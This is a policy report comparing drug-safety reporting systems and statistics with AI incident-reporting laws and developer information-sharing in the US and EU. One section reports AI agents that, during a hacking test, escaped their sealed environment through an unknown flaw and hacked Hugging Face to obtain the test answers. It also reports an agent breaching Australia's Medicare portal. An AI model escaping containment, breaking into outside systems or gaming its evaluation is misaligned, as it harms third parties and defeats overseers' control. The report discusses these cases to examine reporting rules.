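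The *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025) divides a case report into 272 fields and specifies who may see each one.

| Reader | Fields available | Narrative | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| European regulators | 272 | Yes | Authorised staff only |
| Drug companies | 230, or all 272 for reports they sent | Yes | Formal request and confidentiality undertaking to read the narratives of others' reports |
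| European academics | 228 | No | Research request and confidentiality undertaking |
| World Health Organization and some foreign regulators | 134 | No | Data arrangement or specific request |
| The public | 53 | No | None |

The largest group of fields hidden from the public is about the patient. Academics can see 87 of the 96 patient fields, and the public can see four. The agency also hides which national regulator sent the report, because that would reveal the country, and a rare reaction in a small country might be enough to identify someone.

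Academics who request data from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describe their question, their method and how they will check for identifying details before they publish. They may not pass the data on. The EMA does not judge the quality of the research. It asks for a copy of any article five business days before publication, for information only. An AI developer usually keeps more control. Anthropic, for instance, could have vetoed METR's October review.

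Europe has recently tightened the privacy rules. In April 2025 the EMA limited the academic data to institutions in the European Economic Area (EEA), which comprises the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and removed two free-text fields that occasionally contained personal details. Caetano's *Updates on EudraVigilance* explains that in July, after the EU's data protection supervisor had audited the system, the EMA told everyone who submits reports to mask personal data. The EU has also expanded companies' monitoring duties. According to the EMA's *Signal management*, a pilot has ended in which only the makers of listed substances had to look for warning signs in EudraVigilance, and updated duties now apply to every company with a medicine authorised in the EEA. Most of the new rules took effect in February 2026, according to Britain's regulator, the MHRA.

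The MHRA runs the Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from patients, health workers and companies, with the same 15-day and 90-day deadlines. Anyone can look up a drug and see how many reports mention each kind of reaction. Researchers have to apply for more detail.

### Finding a warning without knowing how many people took the drug

The FDA warns that its adverse-event database contains duplicates and unverified claims, and that nobody can use it to calculate how often a reaction occurs. A thousand reports about a drug might come from ten thousand users or ten million. Regulators instead check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug.

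Take an invented database with 1,000 reports about the painkiller and 100,000 about all other drugs.

| | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

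ROR = (*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (30 × 99,000) ÷ (970 × 1,000) ≈ 3.06

Liver failure therefore accounts for about three times as large a share of reports about the painkiller as of reports about other drugs. With 30 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ROR runs from about 2.1 to 4.4. With only three cases among 100 reports, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from just under 1 to almost 10, and the result could easily be due to chance. Evans, Waller and Davis, who introduced the PRR in 2001, therefore suggested looking into a drug only if the PRR was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of chance, was at least 4.

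The number of users cancels out of the calculation. Suppose *N* people take the painkiller, a share *r* of them have liver failure, a share *q* have some other event, and doctors report the same share *p* of both. Then *a* = *Nrp* and *b* = *Nqp*, so *a* ÷ *b* = *r* ÷ *q*. The number of users and the reporting rate cancel in the same way for the other drugs, so it doesn't matter if *p* is small or differs from one drug to another.

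The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does not measure how many people were hurt. A drug that tripled every kind of harm would have an ROR of 1, because each harm's share of the drug's reports would stay the same.

Doctors can report liver failure more readily than headaches without biasing the ROR, as long as that preference is equally strong for every drug. The preference does shift the PRR slightly, though hardly at all for rare events. Publicity breaks this condition because it changes how likely one reaction to one drug is to be reported.

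Suppose the painkiller is no worse for the liver than other medicines. It would normally have ten reports of liver failure and 990 of other events, and both ratios would be 1. Then a television programme links it to liver failure, and for a few months doctors who see a patient with a failing liver ask about the painkiller and report three times as many of these cases. The database now has 30 reports of liver failure and 990 of other events, for a PRR of 2.9 and an ROR of 3. This is almost the same table as the one for a dangerous drug. Waiting for more reports will not help to distinguish the two if the new ones come from people who saw the programme.

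The same calculation would be of little use on developers' threat reports. It could compare fraud's share of OpenAI's published cases with its share of Anthropic's without needing the number of users. But each company picks its cases by its own idea of what is notable, so the result would mostly reflect differences in selection. The calculation might work better on one developer's complete records, for example to see whether a new feature accounts for an unusual share of the confirmed fraud.

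### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with a fuller count, often from close monitoring of hospital patients. In the median study, 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85 percent.

More recent reviews show that reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022) cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that makes large areas of skin come away, had reached the national monitoring programme. In a set of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions, 47.5 percent of cases were reported. At one Australian hospital, 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions were reported.

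These are all reactions that a doctor would find hard to miss, yet the reporting rate at the Australian hospital was 18 times the Canadian one. A hundred reports would represent 140 cases at the Australian rate and 2,500 at the Canadian rate. Multiplying a national total by 17 therefore cannot correct it for under-reporting, and an analyst who applied that figure to AI misuse would have even less reason to trust the result.

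Trends in these reports have the same weakness. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Drugs may have become more dangerous, or doctors and companies may have begun to report more of the harm.

Companies sometimes miss legal deadlines for reporting adverse events. The clearest recent evidence concerns medical devices such as implants, which have similar reporting rules to medicines. Manufacturers missed the FDA's deadline in nearly 30 percent of device reports, according to research described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

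In 2019 the FDA announced that it was ending a programme that let manufacturers send spreadsheets of incidents instead of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* that found the agency had kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public. Of these reports, 57 percent identified no problem with the device or its use, and 11 percent wrongly said that they covered a single event, an error that alone hid nearly 12,000 events. A law on AI misuse could fail in the same way if it let an agency exempt a developer from reporting each incident individually without telling the public.

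### A dangerous statin and a false alarm

Spontaneous reports can reveal a large enough danger even when most cases go unreported. Cerivastatin was a statin, a type of drug that lowers cholesterol. All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle breaks down and can damage the kidneys. By the summer of 2001, the FDA had reports of 31 Americans who had died of it while taking cerivastatin, and in August the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the drug.

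Staffa, Chang and Green (2002) of the FDA compared these deaths with the number of prescriptions. Cerivastatin had 3.16 reported deaths per million prescriptions, 16 to 80 times the rate for four other statins. Doctors might have been more likely to report a death from a newer drug, but this would explain the gap only if they were at least 16 times as likely to do so.

Statins also produced a false alarm. FDA analysts searching the database found more reports than expected of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins. The agency then reviewed 41 clinical trials that randomly assigned people to a statin or a placebo. Nine of about 64,000 people on statins had developed ALS, compared with ten of about 56,000 on placebo. In 2008 the FDA announced that the trials did not support a link, though it planned further study. Many statin users are at an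 age when ALS is more common anyway, which may explain the extra reports.

The FDA posts a quarterly list of drugs with a possible new risk that it is still evaluating, as its *New safety information or potential signals* describes. Some of these risks will be confirmed, as with cerivastatin, and others will not, as with statins and ALS. Readers can follow what happened to each.

### Sentinel: the data stay where they are

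The trials could settle the ALS question because they had recorded every participant, including those who stayed well. For most drugs, the nearest equivalent is the records held by insurers and hospitals, who are reluctant to hand over millions of medical histories. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to find a way to use such data, and the agency built a network called Sentinel.

Each participating insurer or hospital system copies its records into a common format, so that a prescription date, for example, is in the same place everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to the participants. They run it on their own computers, check the output, and send back summary results, such as the number of people who took a drug and the number who then had a particular diagnosis, which the centre adds up. Patient records usually stay with the organisation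 that holds them.

The FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 2010. It soon received far more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older drug that dabigatran was replacing. But doctors already know that warfarin causes bleeding, so few report it. In an early test, Sentinel's pilot version counted bleeding in everyone who had started either drug. In 2012 the FDA reported that serious bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new warfarin users as among new dabigatran users.

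That quick answer was only partly right because it didn't fully allow for differences between the two groups, such as age. Graham and colleagues (2015) compared about 134,000 older patients more carefully and found that dabigatran caused much less bleeding in the brain than warfarin but 28 percent more in the gut. Even when a distributed query corrects for selective reporting, researchers still have to adjust for differences in which patients take the drug.

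### Sending one question to several AI developers

An AI version of Sentinel would let developers answer the same question without sharing their users' conversations. Suppose a university acts as the coordinating centre and asks three developers how many accounts each closed for confirmed invoice fraud in September. It also asks for two denominators, the number of active accounts and the number that investigators reviewed for fraud.

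| Developer | Active accounts | Reviewed | Confirmed fraud | Confirmed per million active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 40,000 | 8,000 | 40 |
| B | 50 million | 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| C | 10 million | 5,000 | 400 | 40 |

B appears to have a quarter as much fraud as the others, perhaps only because it reviewed fewer accounts (20 per million, compared with 200 at A and 500 at C).

The university could test this by having people pose as fraudsters, with the consent of each company's management but without the knowledge of its investigators. If A caught 80 of 100 test accounts and B caught ten of 100, A's 8,000 confirmed frauds would imply about 10,000 real ones, or 50 per million accounts. B's 500 would imply about 5,000, or 100 per million, twice A's rate. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the testers imitate real fraudsters, who may be better at hiding.

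The developers would first have to agree on what to count. Sentinel uses the diagnosis codes that American hospitals already record for billing. No equivalent code exists for invoice fraud, so the university would have to supply a written definition and perhaps a classifier, and check that it worked equally well on each company's data. Developers would also have to report how much of their traffic they could not search. If half of a developer's business use has zero data retention or runs through Amazon, its count covers only the other half.

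Summary answers protect privacy less well than they seem to, even with a minimum group size. Suppose one query returns 23 confirmed frauds in Belgium and another returns 22 in Belgium outside Ghent. Both numbers are large enough to publish, but together they reveal one fraudster in Ghent. To prevent this, the university would have to keep track of every question it had asked and refuse some new ones, or add small random errors to the answers. It also couldn't tell whether A and B had banned the same man without comparing details that identify him.

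Verification is the bigger problem. An insurer in Sentinel records a diagnosis because it pays the bill, and it usually has little reason to care whether dabigatran looks dangerous. An AI developer would be answering questions about its own product. It could apply the definition narrowly, or give B's kind of answer and let readers draw a favorable conclusion. An auditor would need to run the program on the developer's premises, then read random samples of the accounts the program had counted and the accounts it hadn't. Someone outside the company would therefore still see private conversations, though perhaps a few hundred rather than millions.

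### Misusers, victims and the missing doctor

A patient with liver failure wants his doctor to know what he took, and a drug's effect on the liver doesn't change when the FDA names the drug in its quarterly list. An invoice fraudster tries to hide what he is doing, and he can change his behaviour when a report describes it. If developers announced that they were counting requests to imitate a supplier's emails, he could ask for help with "a polite letter to customers" instead. The count would then fall while the fraud continued.

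Another difference from medicines is that the harm falls on someone other than the user. Most people who suffer a side effect have the packet at home and can identify the medicine. The contractors who paid the fraudster never used the chatbot, so encouraging them to report would not reveal the model's part in the fraud.

With AI misuse, no one is in the position of the doctor in Ohio, who knows both what the man took and what happened to him, has the training to suspect a link, and works for neither the manufacturer nor the regulator.

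A distributed query might connect a developer's conversations with a victim's loss in a few cases. The fraudster's letters all gave new bank details, so a contractor's bank knows the number of the account that received the money. If the bank passed that number to the university, each developer could search its conversations for the number and answer yes or no. A match would show that a model had helped with a fraud that the victim reported as an ordinary scam. But if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, even answering yes might disclose part of a message's contents. And if the police sent the number, the developers would be searching millions of people's conversations to find one suspect.

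## Reporting laws and sharing agreements for AI developers

Drug companies have had to report harm to regulators for decades. AI developers first faced similar duties in August 2025 in the EU and in January 2026 in California. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. These laws cover severe incidents, and none requires a developer to report how much fraud or spying it has found. The reports developers do make go to officials.

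### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this causes death or injury.
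- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Human misuse falls mainly under the second heading, which is narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

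The other two states copied this definition but chose different deadlines and recipients. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
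| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
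| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| First yearly summary | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

SB 53 had been in force for nearly six weeks when the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, but it did not require OpenAI to report anything. Even a shooting with 60 deaths would not have qualified, because a shooting by a person is not one of the three kinds of conduct. The 24-hour rule would not have applied either, since it covers only incidents that already meet the definition.

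Foiled attempts are missing too. If a user got expert help with a pathogen but the developer banned him before he made anything, no harm would have resulted, so the second heading would not apply. Legislators who want to know how often people try to make such weapons would probably find reports of these attempts the most useful.

A developer's report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a brief description. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The public gets only the yearly summary, which combines the incidents and removes the names. The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

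California's first incident summary is due within weeks. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists it among the reports that agencies owe the Legislature, with a space for a link. A summary with no incidents would not show that nothing serious happened in 2026, because serious events can fall outside the definition of an incident. Removing a developer's name from a recorded incident may do little to hide its identity, since only a handful of companies train models this large.

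All three laws also let a state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California could accept a federal rule under which it receives none. California's yearly summary could then contain less information once federal reporting began.

### Outside audits

Illinois's SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, will require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes the audit rule as the first in any state AI law. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings.

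The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The company has no veto, whereas Anthropic had one for METR's October review.

The audit covers the section of SB 315 on safety plans and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would examine incident reporting only as far as the developer's safety plan describes how it handles incidents. A developer could pass the audit without anyone counting the misuse cases it had closed.

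According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29.

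The accord sets calendar dates for audits, so nobody has to decide whether an incident was bad enough to justify one. But a company that missed a date would be breaking a promise without breaking the law. The audits will add to public knowledge only if someone publishes the findings. If the January standards covered the number of misuse cases a company closed and the number it disclosed, an auditor could check both figures, which outsiders would need to estimate the probability that a case is published.

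### Two duties in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

The reporting threshold is much lower than in the American laws. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a man in Lyon used a chatbot to plan a murder, one death might be enough, although the developer could dispute that its model had led to the killing. Three contractors losing the price of a roof would probably not count as a serious incident.

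The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Meta refused, but is still bound by Article 55. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that, according to the code, companies cannot reconstruct everything about an incident afterwards, so what they choose to log beforehand matters.

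Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, or two days in certain urgent cases, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A company that built the system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead.

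The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under *Article 113*, Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists Article 73's reporting duty as also in force from August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as machinery. Until those rules apply, it is unclear whom Article 73 binds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the new timetable to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

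The Act requires officials to protect confidential information in these reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reports under the two articles go to different bodies, and nobody has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public. The EU may therefore learn about more cases than California but publish even less.

### Two breaches that tested the triggers

Two events in 2026 showed how much these definitions leave out. In both, AI agents acted in ways nobody had asked for, so neither is a case of human misuse. They still test the laws, because the American ones were written partly to cover loss of control.

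On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing two models' hacking skills in a sealed computing environment, with the usual safety classifiers turned off. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

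Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the state laws would require OpenAI to report this. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that favours stronger reporting rules. Three of the four headings require physical injury or catastrophic harm, which left only the one about deception. It has three parts, and they found each of them uncertain:

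- The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. Public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
- The breach occurred during a test, which could exempt it. But the test was meant to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The incident had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

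They object that a developer often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows a greater risk, without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

Only California's law was in force in July. Even if it had clearly required OpenAI to report the breach, the public would have learned very little. OpenAI would have sent the state a date and a short description, both exempt from records requests, and the breach would have appeared anonymously in a summary six months later. OpenAI disclosed more in its voluntary statement but did not make clear how secure the test environment was, how it detected the breach, or how quickly it warned Hugging Face.

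In the second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

If the effects were minor, the three categories of incident that require injury or catastrophe do not apply, and the fourth would again depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI. Even if a report had been filed, it might not have reached Australia. California's law lets officials pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities". None of the three laws requires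 a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into.

If a human hacker used a model to enter the same portal, the incident would be even further from meeting the definition, because the model would not be acting without oversight and would not normally need to deceive its developer. The cases in Anthropic's September report, including the Russian espionage group and the police bureau that monitored dissidents, would almost certainly not have been reported to any of the three states.

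### What six developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 has no harm threshold, so it can cover incidents that the state laws miss. Anthropic, OpenAI and the four other signatories share information about model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Two of the companies that promised audits to the White House, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not signatories.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines the second category, threats, narrowly as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. A thief who steals an API key would qualify, and a user with a jailbreak might. A fraudster who pays for his own account and simply asks the model to write a letter probably would not.

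Recipients may use the information for nine purposes related to safety and security, none of which is informing the public. They can use it to improve their threat detection, safeguards, monitoring and incident response; test their models; look for weaknesses in their own systems; train models more safely; do safety research; and write internal policies.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not say how many warnings were exchanged or give an example of an improvement. Its page on the agreement lists three public updates, the first of which announced the agreement. The companies may well be learning a lot from one another, but outsiders cannot tell whether they share warnings often or hardly ever. Even a yearly count of warnings by category would help,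 and it would not expose anyone's secrets.

### Narrow triggers or wide ones

The Forum argues that compulsory reporting should stay narrow. If the law covered every anomaly and false alarm, serious reports would be lost among trivial ones. Vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, making their figures impossible to compare. Short deadlines could produce unreliable reports if they were set on the assumption that a company had already found the cause. The Forum would therefore leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary sharing. It also cautions against letting a voluntary warning trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less.

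That last point is persuasive, and few companies contribute to the automated exchange for cyber threats even with legal protection. The argument about near misses has a larger drawback than the Forum acknowledges. Under the Forum's own agreement, at most six companies would know about a near miss, and they could not use what they received to inform the public.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on what officials and the public could learn from an incident. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anybody was harmed. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also think officials should be able to publish information where appropriate. After the Hugging Face breach, many of the best questions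 came from outsiders and from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could ask them only because the incident was public. Another drawback of voluntary disclosure is that a company that describes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), suggested that developers report harms and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts, a wider audience than the regulator alone but narrower than the public. Only developers that contributed would receive reports from the others, which would give each company a reason to take part. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to governments. Some of the people who wrote the proposal worked at Google DeepMind, so the idea of sharing reports beyond the regulator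 had some support within the industry.

The two sides mostly have different reports in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. Large numbers of 72-hour notices would overwhelm a small state office, as the Forum fears, but a quarterly table of confirmed cases by type would not. Medicine regulators already separate urgent reports from periodic ones. The Forum's concern about inconsistent definitions also applies to the table, but a regulator could reduce that problem by writing the definitions itself.

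### Which remedy suits which duty

An AI reporting law could borrow five features, suited to different duties, from cybersecurity and drug safety: a time limit on secrecy, protection from liability, coded reports without names, distributed queries that collect only totals, and contract clauses that exempt certain facts from confidentiality.

| Duty | Feature that would help | Main cost | What it cannot reach |
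|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Coded reports for single cases, distributed queries for totals, and a liability shield where the law is unclear | An agency would hold reports on people whom nobody has charged | Conversations that no longer exist |
| Classification | A distributed query run by an inspector general | The public has to trust the total | Uses that officials consider lawful |
| Customer contracts | A carve-out for facts about misuse | Some customers may switch to models they run themselves | Prompts that the developer never held |
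| Investigations | A secrecy deadline | A deadline that is too short could alert a suspect | Cases the developer knows only from a secret demand |

The coded report would need new legislation in the United States, because the Stored Communications Act has no exception like the one that lets doctors report side effects. Congress could add an exception for reports to a named agency that replace the user's name with a number. In Europe, a report about an alleged crime would probably also need specific legal authorisation. The police would want to search the collected reports, so the law would have to limit their access. Otherwise, developers would in effect be sending the police files on thousands of people. A distributed query avoids most of this danger, but while it can show that invoice fraud doubled, it can't show banks what the new fraudulent letters look like.

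Congress could also extend the liability shield in the 2015 act on cyber threats to cover sharing information about fraud. The shield should protect only the sharing. If it also covered the failure that a company reported, a developer could use a report to escape a lawsuit from the victims. The extension would not affect European law, or a company that doesn't want to share.

Misuse in classified settings is harder to disclose. A secrecy deadline would achieve little, because American officials can classify information for ten years or more, and by then nobody will be using the same models. An inspector general could instead count flagged prompts and confirmed misuse inside the classified network and release only the totals. Someone with clearance would have to check the count. The totals could include how many people had misused a model to seek nuclear weapons data, without revealing the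 data itself.

California's SB 53 bars developers from making contracts that stop employees who work on critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies that evaluate models for developers get no protection from retaliation. A similar rule for customer contracts could void any term that prevents a developer from reporting misuse in a form that doesn't identify the customer. If this were a law rather than each company's choice, no developer would lose customers to a rival that promised more secrecy. The law would still not give Anthropic the prompts that Amazon stores.

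A deadline on secrecy works best for investigations because the need for secrecy usually ends. A developer that published bare entries like those in Project Zero's trial could add the full account after six months, unless a judge extended the delay. It could then give the dates of any extension, as AT&T did. If the developer learned of the fraud only from a warrant it may not mention, it would have to delay even the bare entry.

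None of the five features would have made the invoice fraudster's case public in May, because no confidentiality duty was keeping it private. Only a compulsory count would reliably include him, and it would fit conveniently into the existing state laws. These require large developers to send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Legislators could also require a public table of accounts closed for confirmed misuse, by type, with the number of accounts reviewed as the denominator.
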